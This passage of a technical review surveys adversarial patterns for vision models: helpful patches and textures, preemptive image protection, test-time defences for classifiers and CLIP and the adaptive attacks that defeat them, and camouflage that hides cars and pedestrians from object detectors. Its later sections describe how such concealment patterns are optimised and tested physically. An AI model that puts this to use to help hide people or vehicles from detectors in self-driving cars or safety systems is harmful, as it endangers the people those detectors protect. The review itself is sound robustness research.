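| Traffic sign | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (0.76) |
| Car | 1 of 3 (0.65) | 1 of 3 (0.73) | 3 of 3 (0.83) |
| Aircraft carrier | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (0.78) |
| Tram | 3 of 3 (0.49) | 3 of 3 (0.55) | 3 of 3 (0.77) |

The network was right on seven of the 15 views without a patch, on the same seven with the flat patches, and on all 15 with the 3D patches. Pestana and colleagues attribute the improvement to simulating light and viewing angle. However, they also made each 3D patch for the model they tested it on, while the flat patches came from photographs of other vehicles. Either difference could explain the result. They add that flat patches lose much of their effect when printed, but they did not print any, and the four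 printed patches described above were flat and helped.

Pestana and colleagues also optimised the entire surface of some vehicles, and the textures sometimes contained recognisable parts. A door handle appeared on a car whose model had none, and rectangular headlamps appeared on a jeep whose model had round ones. For traffic lights, the optimisation favoured a black housing over grey or yellow. They suggest that manufacturers could use such hints. However, these results may only reflect which jeeps and traffic lights are common in ImageNet, in which case they would be poor advice in a country where traffic lights are yellow.

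### Patches for object detectors

A self-driving car has to find a pedestrian before it can label one. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, Si, Li and colleagues (2023) designed patches for people to wear, optimised to lower a detector's loss for both the label and the position of the bounding box. Each patch sits at the centre of the object and covers at most a quarter of its bounding box.

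They ran the largest physical test of helpful markings described here. They printed patches for cups, people, bottles and laptops, filmed each in four settings, and took about 100 frames from each video. They apparently added frost to the frames afterwards in software. Averaged over the four objects and four settings, the share of objects that the detectors found accurately and confidently was:

| Detector | Frost, no patch | Frost, patch | Clear, no patch | Clear, patch |
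|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.6% | 55.8% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| SSD | 14.5% | 44.2% | 81.2% | 87.9% |

Si and colleagues report an average improvement of 30 per cent, which matches the two frost columns. In clear conditions Faster R-CNN was already close to its maximum score, and in one setting its score for cups fell from 100 to 89.5 per cent. Si and colleagues had also trained the patches on the same kind of artificial frost. The test shows that the patches still work after being printed and filmed, but it provides little evidence about real frost, which would settle unevenly on the patch and the lens.

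### Comparison with fiducial markers

Robotics already has markings that are easy for machines to recognise. A fiducial marker is a fixed pattern that people put in a scene as a reference point. One common type, the AprilTag, is a square black-and-white code. Software finds the tag, reads its number and works out where it is relative to the camera. *YoloTag* (2024) describes how drones navigate by tracking several such markers.

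Salman and colleagues point out that AprilTags work only at short range and lose accuracy at some viewing angles. The vision system also needs software to read them, and it fails completely if something covers the tag. An object with an optimised pattern works with an existing classifier, which may still recognise the object when the pattern is hidden.

For many robots, a tag such as an AprilTag is still the better choice. It identifies the exact object, so a robot can tell one coffee pot from another, and gives the object's full position and orientation. Reading it also does not depend on the weights of any particular network. Salman and colleagues did not compare their landing pad with one carrying an AprilTag, so their experiment gives no reason to replace tags where the software can already read them. Optimised patterns make most sense on objects that other people's classifiers have to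 recognise, such as road signs.

The two approaches are also converging. *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (2026) notes that neural networks can now detect markers of any custom design, and that designers can optimise the whole system. Optimising the whole system requires control of both the marker and the network, which a factory may have but a road engineer does not.

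### Choosing a design

A patch is cheaper than a texture and can go on an existing object, but a flat patch looks distorted from the side and can't be seen from behind. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for attacks on robot arms. Flat patches often lost their effect when the camera moved with the robot's wrist, so the team optimised a texture for a whole 3D object instead. They started with coarse patterns and added fine ones later, because a distant camera cannot resolve fine detail. The optimisation is the same whether a texture is meant to help or harm the model, so both methods should also work for helpful textures. A flat design is enough for a landing pad that a camera always views from above.

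Larger markings work better, but they can interfere with the object's other uses. A patch across the face of a traffic sign would make it harder for drivers to read, so Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, confine the pattern to a border around the sign. They first optimise the border until a network assigns it to the right class with no sign present, then continue with images inside it. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy on disturbed images was up to 10.81 points higher with a border made for ResNet-50 than with Salman and colleagues' method. *quARtet Marker* (2026) describes a similar conflict on laboratory containers handled by robots, where a marker shaped to show its orientation more clearly can take up the flat surface that the gripper needs.

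The evidence on simulating weather during optimisation is mixed. Si and colleagues trained patches with and without simulated frost and tested both on frosty images. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 14.0 to 22.0 with the frost-trained patches and from 14.3 to 17.8 with the others. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), a study of attacks, simulated weather did not help; for one patch layout, the measured effect was 67.43 per cent without it and 62.43 per cent with it. Salman and colleagues' patches still worked under 15 types of image corruption without training on any of them. It therefore seems sensible to simulate a condition that is known to occur in use, and to keep a version trained without it for comparison. Variation in position, size and angle belongs in the training of every design.

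None of this applies directly to LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and so responds mainly to shape. *OBJVanish* (2025) found that altering a single object did not reliably hide it from different LiDAR detectors, but that combinations of several objects had more effect. Making an object easier for LiDAR to detect might likewise require placing extra objects beside it, but this is a guess based on the results of an attack.

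### Testing the finished object

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Padetbench* that physical experiments are slow and that uncontrolled changes in the scene make their results inconsistent. Simulation is therefore useful for narrowing down the designs, with photographs of the printed object as the final check. Each pair of photographs should show the object in the same place and light, once with the marking and once without. The tester can then count corrections and breakages separately, which the percentages for the printed patches do not allow. The camera positions should differ from those used in the optimisation, and if the marking is meant for fog, some of the photographs should be taken in real fog.

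The test should also include a plain patch of the same size and colour. Pestana and colleagues found that even a black square on a car changed the predictions of several networks, so a change after adding a patch does not show that its pattern matters. A printed photograph of the same kind of object is a tougher control, and the comparison should include an AprilTag if the software can read one. Testers should also try the marking on other networks and on the wrong objects, as later sections describe.

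Tests should also check whether a patch makes other objects in the scene harder to detect. Si and colleagues found that, on average, it did not, but they call for more realistic tests of whether a pedestrian wearing a patch makes a pedestrian without one harder to detect. A tester can film two people together, first with neither wearing a patch and then with only one wearing it, and compare how often the detector finds the person who never wears the patch.

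## Protecting images against attack

Snow, blur and awkward camera angles degrade an image independently of the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker searches for the small change that does the most damage. Moon and colleagues describe such attacks as much harder to guard against. A loss-lowering perturbation can still help by moving the image further from the decision boundary.

The owner of a photograph can add a loss-lowering perturbation before an attacker gets the image, or the operator of a classifier can add one just before classification, when the attack may already have happened. Both usually have to lower the loss on the classifier's own prediction, which is usually right before an attack. After a successful attack, the prediction is wrong, so lowering the loss on it only reinforces the attack. This explains much of the difference in how well the two approaches have worked.

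### Protecting a photograph before upload

Moon and colleagues consider a user who uploads a photograph to a service that tags images automatically. An attacker intercepts the file and alters it slightly so that the service gives it a wrong and perhaps insulting tag. The user's only advantage is that they have the image before the attacker does.

The method uses a robust region, the set of images whose label stays the same under any change within the attacker's budget ε. A correctly classified image can lie outside this region if it is close to a decision boundary. To protect such an image, the defender moves it into the region without changing its label, using a separate budget δ.

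Lowering the loss on the image alone does not guarantee this, since the loss may be low at one point and high a short distance away. Moon and colleagues therefore lower the loss that remains after the strongest attack they can find:

minimise over p the maximum over a of L(f(a), t), with p within δ of x and a within ε of p

Here x is the original photograph, p is the protected version, a is an attacked copy of p, and t is the label the classifier gives to x. The procedure alternates between the two searches:

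1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within δ of it.
2. Run PGD uphill from several random points around the current image to find attacked copies.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at each attacked copy and average the results.
4. Move the protected image downhill along that average, and return it to within δ of the original if it has gone too far.

If even the worst attacked copy of an image has a loss below 0.69, the label cannot have changed, so the image is inside the robust region. Moon and colleagues found that 99.3 per cent of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images met this condition after protection. However, they estimated the worst case with PGD, and stronger attacks still succeeded on some of these images.

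### What the attacker knows

Moon and colleagues tested the method against two kinds of attacker. The grey-box attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know that the image is protected, and so attacks it as if it were the original. The white-box attacker also knows the protection procedure and all its settings. It first tries to recover the original by running the procedure backwards, raising the loss instead of lowering it, and then attacks the reconstruction.

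The table shows the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three of which use gradients. The defender and the attacker can change an image up to the same limit, which applies either to the change in each brightness value or to the overall length of the change.

| Images and budget | No attack | Attack, no protection | Protected, grey-box attacker | Protected, white-box attacker |
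|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 86.72% | 51.68% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 90.85% | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 56.24% | 27.52% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| ImageNet, length 3.0 | 54.99% | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |

With the per-value budgets, the white-box attacker achieved nothing, despite knowing more than the grey-box attacker, because the two attacks are scored differently. A grey-box attack counts if it stays within ε of the protected image, while a white-box attack must land within ε of the original, which the attacker has never seen. A single pixel outside the limit disqualifies the attack. Reconstruction worked well when the protection started from the original image, but much less well when it started from a random point. With random starts, about 80 per cent of the reconstructions in a CIFAR-10 test with the length budget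 ended up near the edge of the permitted distance from the original.

A real attacker need not accept this rule, because the user has discarded the original and nobody can compare the attacked image with it. An attacker who knows about the protection can also ignore the protection and use the grey-box attack. The lower of the two protected figures in each row is therefore the better estimate. By that estimate, protection adds 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet with the per-value budgets, and 8 and 10 points with the length budgets, which are still large gains for a change that is hard to see.

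The protection seems somewhat tailored to PGD, the attack used in its own optimisation. On ImageNet with the per-value budget, the protected images scored 55.79 per cent against PGD and 47.14 per cent against AutoAttack, a gap of almost 9 points. Without protection, the gap was less than 5 points.

One experiment by Moon and colleagues does not depend on the choice of attack. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This makes it possible to calculate a distance within which no attack can change the label. They measured the share of images that were correctly classified and had a guaranteed distance at least as large as the length budget. Protection raised this share from 55.58 to 77.95 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 12.68 to 27.89 per cent on ImageNet.

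Networks can also be trained specifically for protected images. Each training step perturbs an image to lower its loss, attacks the result and then adjusts the weights. The original images can stay close to a decision boundary as long as their protected versions do not, which relaxes the usual trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet with the per-value budget, accuracy without an attack was 61.01 per cent, compared with 56.24 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Accuracy under the grey-box AutoAttack rose by only about one point.

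### Later preemptive methods

Moon and colleagues' method requires the user to have the gradients of the service's own classifier, which few services would provide. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) drop this requirement in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*. One network predicts the label, a second supplies the gradients, and the protection is meant to work on networks the user has never seen. The second network is an adversarially trained network from a public collection, because the gradients of such networks tend to transfer better to other networks.

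Their procedure has two stages. The first takes a step that lowers the loss on the predicted label. The second takes a step of an ordinary attack and reflects it through the starting image:

reflected image = 2 × starting image − attacked image

An attack's mirror image differs from the best downhill perturbation. Li and colleagues measured nearly right angles between the two, which also suggests this. Wang, Chang and colleagues argue that the downhill step lowers the loss faster but fits the second network too closely, while the reflected step works better on unfamiliar networks. At both stages they average the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

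One preemptive method reportedly protects a CIFAR-10 image in 0.02 seconds and an ImageNet image in 0.26 seconds, 28 to 1,696 times faster than earlier preemptive methods. Across 11 networks and seven attacks, its reported accuracy was 5 per cent higher than the best earlier method's under attack and 3.7 per cent higher without an attack. JPEG compression and a diffusion-based purification method distorted the protected images but did not cancel the protection.

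Their adaptive attack did much more damage, leaving protected images with an advantage of only 2.2 per cent over unprotected ones. The attacker applies the same protection to the protected image a second time, measures the resulting change, and subtracts it from the protected image. Despite the random noise in the procedure, the second perturbation is similar enough to the first that subtracting it removes most of the protection.

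Wang, Chang and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic, because the user can keep the choice of gradient network secret. But the choice may be easy to guess if users pick from a public collection of robust networks, since an attacker can download the same collection and try each one.

Preemptive protection also has two limits that no choice of algorithm removes. According to Wang, Chang and colleagues, it does not work when the classifier has no robustness, and it protects only images processed in advance. It therefore suits a photographer or a user of a face-recognition app better than the operator of a service that receives images from strangers.

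### Raising confidence at the moment of classification

An operator can put the anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues in front of any existing classifier without retraining it. When an image arrives, the layer asks the classifier for its prediction t, takes K signed steps that lower the loss on t, and passes the result to the classifier for the final answer:

g(x) = f(x + d), where d approximately minimises L(f(x + d), t)

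The main experiments use two steps (K = 2) of size 0.15, which together can change a brightness value by 0.3 of its range, almost ten times the attacker's usual limit of 8/255. The change can be this large because nobody will look at the modified image.

The first results came from Alfarra and colleagues, who tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's output probabilities. With 10,000 queries per image, NES cut the network's accuracy to 4.8 per cent, but with the layer in place, accuracy stayed at 72.7 per cent. They also added the layer to five adversarially trained networks, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about 19 percentage points on average. On the strongest network, trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), it rose from 60.53 to 79.21 per cent. Accuracy on clean images barely changed in any of these tests.

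As that last result suggests, the layer doesn't move the decision boundary. If the classifier has labelled an image "truck", the layer makes "truck" more probable, so the final answer is still "truck". That answer was already right if the image really shows a truck. If it shows a cat that an attacker has altered, the layer makes the classifier more confident in the attacker's label.

The earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01, shows how an attack can nevertheless appear to fail. Moving every input by 0.3 shifts the logit by 9.2. A logit of 0.5 becomes 9.7, and a logit of −0.5 becomes −9.7. Both logits keep their sign, so the labels don't change.

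The layer does change the loss an attacker can measure. Without the layer, the loss on the true label rises from 0.47 to 0.69 as the image moves from a logit of 0.5 to the boundary, and an attacker can follow that slope. With the layer, the loss stays at about 0.0001 up to the boundary and then jumps to more than 9. In a deep network, the true label's probability can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss to zero, which leaves no slope to follow. Attacks that rely on gradients or on changes in the output probabilities then stop too early, even though a misclassified image is just as close as before.

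### Testing the layer again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested this explanation on the AWP network. They used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label and so is unaffected by inflated confidence. They also computed attacks on the network without the layer and tested the resulting images on the network with it. The first row of the table is Alfarra and colleagues' own measurement.

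| Attack on the AWP network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 60.53% | 79.21% |
| Improved PGD, computed on the bare network | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| RayS, 10,000 queries per image | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The layer made no difference in either of the new tests, but classifying an image took eight times as long with it. Even 63.7 per cent is probably too high. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy without the layer to 60.53 per cent, and since the layer does not change the labels, the same attacked images should also fool the network with the layer.

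Alfarra and colleagues had run label-only attacks themselves and measured an accuracy of 86.0 per cent both with and without the layer. Accuracy on clean images was 88.0 per cent, so the attacks had hardly worked on either version. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attacks were set up wrongly or had too few iterations.

Alfarra and colleagues also acknowledged that any attacked image that defeats the bare classifier defeats the layer too. This makes the bare classifier's robustness an upper bound on the layer's in the worst case, although they concluded that it is a lower bound.

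Their remaining argument for the layer is that worst-case attackers are rare and that many commercial services reveal only their outputs. They prove that SimBA, a simple attack of this type, needs more queries when the layer is present, assuming that the layer moves the image along the same direction as the attack. The layer does obstruct attackers who depend on output probabilities. A service could obstruct them more easily by returning only the label, and RayS would succeed in either case.

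The other eight defences that Croce and colleagues examined also run an optimisation or an iterative procedure at classification time, and none clearly improved on a good conventional network. Four of the nine weakened an already robust network. The slowest took 518 times as long as the network it protected, and its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 51.02 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

### Counterattacks on CLIP

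If the prediction may already be wrong, a defence has to change the image without relying on any label. Recent work of this kind has concentrated on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's as the label. It can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on, but without a defence it has almost no resistance to attack.

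Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks. Their method runs PGD to push the image as far as possible from its own embedding:

maximise ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖, with d inside the budget

where E is the part of CLIP that embeds images. This objective contains no label, so strictly speaking the result is not a loss-lowering perturbation. The hope is that an attacked image sits in an unnatural spot among the embeddings, and that almost any strong push will dislodge it.

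The counterattack that protects an attacked image can damage a clean one, so the method first tries to tell them apart. Xing and colleagues noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They call this false stability. Their method adds random noise and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by 20 per cent of its length or more, the method stops there. Otherwise it takes two counterattack steps, or five in the tests against stronger attacks.

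They compared the method with several alternatives on 16 datasets. The attacker ran ten steps of PGD with full access to CLIP but did not know about the defence. The table gives average accuracies.

| Defence | No attack | Attack budget 1/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary, adapted to CLIP | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
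| Combining predictions from flipped and cropped copies | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| Counterattack | 59.75% | 39.17% | 20.63% |

The five-step version lowered average accuracy on clean images further, to 55.99 per cent. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet, from 59.69 per cent without a defence to 49.39 with two steps and 34.00 with five. An operator who does not know how strong the attacks will be therefore has no good way to choose the number of steps.

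The adapted anti-adversary can change a decision because it raises the image's similarity to the leading phrase without holding the other phrases down, so another phrase can gain more and overtake it. This explains how accuracy could rise from 2.70 to 12.01 per cent despite the argument that the anti-adversary cannot change a decision. The drop in accuracy on clean images shows that the adapted version also made some correct decisions wrong.

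### Successors to the counterattack

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, showed how much these results depend on the strength of the attack. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the original counterattack kept 78.8 per cent accuracy against a single PGD step with a budget of 1, but 26.3 per cent against 100 steps with a budget of 4.

Their own version makes several altered copies of the image, for example by blurring it or shifting its colours, and counterattacks each copy. The counterattack is strongest on the copies whose embeddings move most under further alterations, since this movement grows with the strength of the attack. It then averages the predictions. Accuracy on Caltech101 was 82.0 per cent against the weak attack and 80.6 per cent against the strong one. Both were ordinary PGD attacks on CLIP, so the results show the effect of a stronger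 attack but not of one designed to get round the defence.

The same is true of the gains reported for two other successors. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) varies the direction of the push and improves on the original by an average of 9.80 per cent across 16 datasets under PGD. It also includes tests against AutoAttack and another standard attack. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adapts the counterattack to each image and reports a gain of 52.41 per cent over undefended CLIP at a budget of 1/255, with a loss of 1.12 per cent on clean images. Its evaluation explicitly assumes that the attacker is unaware of any defence.

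Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, correct the image's embedding and leave the image unchanged. They keep only the part of the embedding that lies in the directions spanned by the text embeddings, assuming that the attack has mostly pushed the embedding in other directions. They then compare several views of the image with 50 descriptions of each category. On ImageNet, they measured an accuracy of 50.0 per cent under attack and 62.8 per cent without one, compared with 40.0 and 51.7 per cent for the counterattack. They leave resilience to adaptive attackers to future research.

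Comparisons under ordinary attacks do not rank the defences consistently. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which introduces a newer defence for CLIP, reports that the anti-adversary beats the counterattack on all five general image collections. On CIFAR-10 under attack, the anti-adversary scores 78.5 per cent, the counterattack 18.4 and the new defence 53.7. Xing and colleagues had found the opposite order, with 12.39 per cent for the anti-adversary and 28.75 for the counterattack.

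### When the attacker knows about the defence

Xing and colleagues accepted that an adaptive attack might break their method and sketched one in an appendix, but gave no results. In this attack, the attacker approximates the counterattack in one step and looks for an image that CLIP will still misclassify afterwards.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, ran adaptive attacks on the counterattack and on their own defence, which compares an image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. For an attacked image, the differences tend to point the same way. When their directions agree closely enough, the defence uses the average difference to correct the embedding.

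This defence scored an average of 80.94 per cent over 13 datasets against ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255, and 60.20 per cent on clean images. Some information about the right answer must have come from the attack itself, because a defence that only undid the attack could not score higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

Su and Balogh also found that an attacker who uses the true label to decide which way to push an image pushes it away from the correct answer. A defence that can estimate the direction of the push can therefore work out where the correct answer lies. They tested this on six datasets by varying how much the attack depended on the true label. Increasing the attack's budget to half the brightness range should have made it much stronger, but the defence's accuracy rose from 81.36 to 88.74 per cent. An attack that aimed at a chosen wrong label, without using the true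 one, reduced the defence's accuracy to 35.44 per cent.

The adaptive attack goes further. It searches for an image that triggers the correction and that CLIP still misclassifies afterwards. The results, averaged over six datasets, were:

| Defence | Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | Strongest adaptive attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterattack | 16.46% | 1.28% |
| Su and Balogh's correction | 76.67% | 7.21% |

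Both defences lost at least nine-tenths of their accuracy under attack. Su and Balogh call the remaining 7.21 per cent nontrivial, and it is higher than undefended CLIP's accuracy, but it is too low to rely on. They also count it as a benefit that the attack takes longer against their method, but the difference, about 0.65 seconds per image instead of 0.15, is unlikely to deter anyone.

The other successors might not fail as badly, but they also depend on signals that an attacker can compute, such as how far an embedding moves under noise or blurring. An attacker who knows which signal a defence uses can include it in the optimisation. Until someone tests a defence this way, its accuracy under ordinary PGD is best read as its accuracy against attackers who do not know it is there.

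### An order of tests

Croce and colleagues recommend a series of tests for defences that act at classification time. The list below follows their order, except that it starts with a check that needs less computation.

1. Compare the predicted labels with and without the defence, on clean and on attacked images. If they never differ, as with the anti-adversary layer, the defence cannot add any real robustness and the remaining tests are unnecessary.
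2. Compute attacks on the bare model and feed the results to the defended one. The tester should include attempts that raised the loss without changing the label. AutoAttack returns the untouched original when it fails, which makes a defence look better than it is. For one of the nine defences, images from AutoAttack left an accuracy of 60.9 per cent, while images from a PGD attack that kept its failed attempts left 52.2. The bare network had scored 53.9.
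3. Run attacks that use only the model's outputs, on both versions. Square needs the output probabilities and RayS only the label, so a defence that stops Square but not RayS is probably just distorting the probabilities.
4. Run a strong gradient attack through the whole defence, with several loss functions and several starting points.
5. If those gradients vanish or the defence has steps that do not allow them, approximate them. The simplest way is to treat the defence as if it returned the image unchanged when calculating the gradient. Another is to average the gradients at the intermediate images that the defence produces, which is how Croce and colleagues reduced the slowest defence to 3.7 per cent. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker should average over many runs or fix the random seed.
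6. Build an attack for the particular defence. It should do at least as much damage as the ordinary attacks, and if it does less, the tester should suspect the attack before crediting the defence. Su and Balogh tried a second attack on their own method, which aimed to avoid triggering the correction. It left an accuracy of 24.25 per cent, and had they stopped there, the defence would have seemed more than three times as robust as it was.

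## Hiding objects from detectors

An attacker can hide a person or car from an object detector, even in plain view of the camera, with a perturbation that lowers the detector's loss on "no object" far enough. This doesn't work on a classifier because it always returns a label, so the attacker can only replace the right label with a wrong one.

### What a detector returns

A detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhyCamo*, write the output for one box as

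(b_x, b_y, b_w, b_h, b_obj, b_cls)

The first four numbers give the box's centre, width and height. The objectness score, b_obj, is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind, and b_cls is a list of probabilities for labels such as "person" and "car". Some detectors have no objectness score and instead include "background" or "no object" among the labels.

Two filters then reduce the candidates to a final list. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the class score to get a confidence score, and discards boxes below a fixed threshold. When several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident one. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total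 area they cover.

To hide an object, every candidate box for it has to fall below the threshold, because a single surviving box is a detection. Designers therefore usually push down the strongest candidate:

minimise over p the average of max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

where p is the perturbation and s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n candidates. If s is the probability that a box contains an object, the loss on "no object" is −log(1 − s) and the loss on "object" is −log s. When the score drops from 0.90 to 0.45, the first loss falls from 2.30 to 0.60 and the second rises from 0.11 to 0.80.

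That drop hides the object if the detector's threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.4. An operator can therefore undo some attacks by lowering the threshold, though this causes more false alarms. A claim that an attack hides an object is hard to interpret without the threshold. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested two kinds of camouflage on small 3D-printed cars in front of projected scenes. In one set of scenes, all the scores were below 0.55 for the first kind and below 0.22 for the second. The second kind would hide the cars at a threshold of 0.25, but the first might not hide all of them even at 0.5.

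Hiding differs from relabelling, where the detector still draws a box but gives it the wrong label. A program that counts cars will miss a car labelled "suitcase", but a vehicle that brakes for any large obstacle may still stop for it. Many experiments count only correctly labelled boxes as detections, so their results combine hiding with relabelling.

### Measuring concealment

The simplest measure is the miss rate, the share of objects for which the detector returns no acceptable box at a given threshold. The detection rate is 100 per cent minus the miss rate.

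Average precision (AP) combines the results at many thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that a box matches. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100 per cent. A box usually counts as a match if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

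Cao and colleagues argue that AP exaggerates how well an attack hides people. If a patch shrinks the detector's box to the top 40 per cent of a pedestrian, the IoU is 0.4 and the pedestrian counts as missed under AP, although a car would probably still brake. AP also falls when a patch breaks one good box into several fragments.

Their stricter measure is the share of images with at least one hidden person, where a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. When they tested an existing patch on the detector YOLOv3, its success rate was 52.3 per cent by the usual count and 36.2 per cent by the stricter measure. The stricter measure can also give the higher figure, because an image counts even if only one person in a crowd is hidden.

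### Changing the pixels or the object

*TOG*, the object-vanishing attack, changes the pixels of a digital image. The change can be too faint for a person to see, but the attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the detector. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that a physical attacker needs access only to the scene.

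Physical attacks put a visible patch on part of the object or cover its whole surface with a camouflage texture. As with helpful markings, the designer averages the objective over many possible appearances.

Fine patterns blur at a distance, so Bagley and colleagues require their patches to consist of small areas of uniform colour. On digital photographs of people, their best patch reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv2 from 100 to 16.3 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for an earlier patch without this restriction. A patch of random noise reduced it only to 92.2 per cent, so covering part of the body accounts for little of the effect. The starting value is 100 because Bagley and colleagues used the detector's output on the unpatched images as the correct answer.

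### From simulation to a real car

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a camouflage texture on a full-size car. The texture had been optimised in simulation against YOLOv3. They adapted it to a different model of car, enlarged it, printed it on matte film and wrapped the car in it. They then photographed the car outdoors from all sides, at two distances and from a rooftop. Including photographs of the plain car, they collected 394 images.

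The table gives miss rates for the plain and the camouflaged vehicle. The threshold for the real car was 0.25.

| Detector | Simulation, plain → camouflaged | Scale model, plain → camouflaged | Real car, plain → camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

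For YOLOv5, camouflage raised the miss rate by 30.7 points in simulation and 13.1 points on the real car. For RT-DETR, it raised the miss rate by 50.2 points in simulation but only 2.5 on the real car. In one photograph, the camouflage lowered the car's score from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the detection threshold.

Di and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the pattern during transfer and printing, to natural light, and to the robustness of detectors trained on large, varied datasets. The pattern also left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered. But the real car was easier to detect even without the pattern. YOLOv5 missed 28.8 per cent of the plain simulated cars and only 3.9 per cent of the plain real ones, so a weak effect may have been enough to hide many of the simulated cars.

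The camouflage may not have caused the smallest changes measured on the real car. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, in different weather and from different camera positions. RT-DETR missed the camouflaged car 2.5 points more often than the plain one, but SSD and Faster R-CNN missed it less often, by similar amounts (1.4 and 3.2 points).

The camouflage seemed to work better from above, where mostly the covered roof is visible. In drone photographs, YOLOv5 labelled the car "snowboard" and other detectors labelled it "cell phone" or "bottle". These detectors mislabelled the car rather than missing it, and with only 26 photographs and no miss rates, it is hard to say how often this happened.

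Tests on miniature cars have produced stronger results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' camouflage succeeded against YOLOv3 in 96.7 per cent of cases in simulation and 75.2 per cent on a 1:64 model car, though they give no figure for the same car without camouflage. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent on a 1:18 model, depending on the type of detector. It attributes the decline from simulation mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the test sites. These studies used different patterns, so they do not show that miniatures exaggerate the effect, but tests on miniatures are weak evidence about full-size cars. Simulation alone is weaker evidence still, even with a result as strong as the average AP of 0.0677 in *R-PGA* (2026).

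Some physical tests on people report complete success. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches in view of a detection system, which reportedly never detected the volunteers. The study tested each combination of distance and angle 20 times, but even 20 successes in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a patch that fails up to about 14 per cent of the time.

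### Looking natural to people

A pattern that fools a detector may be conspicuous to people nearby. To avoid this, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, first coloured a vehicle like its surroundings. They then adjusted the pattern to draw a vision model's attention away from the vehicle, with a penalty for looking unnatural.

The penalty came from a network trained on 5,000 ratings by GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images. To check these ratings, Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge pictures of seven kinds of camouflage. When GPT-4o was given detailed instructions and examples, its average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the volunteers', compared with 0.60 without that guidance. Both correlations were estimated from only seven averages, which is a small sample.

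In a later comparison, volunteers gave the new pattern 6.0 for naturalness, while four older patterns designed mainly to fool detectors scored between 2.4 and 4.8. The table shows the average precision (AP) of two detectors on a simulated vehicle and on a toy truck covered in printed paper, where lower values mean better concealment.

| Surface | YOLOv8, simulation | GroundingDINO, simulation | YOLOv8, toy truck | GroundingDINO, toy truck |
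|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.556 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.922 |
| Coloured like the surroundings | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.898 | 0.864 |
| Final pattern | 0.218 | 0.120 | 0.838 | 0.802 |

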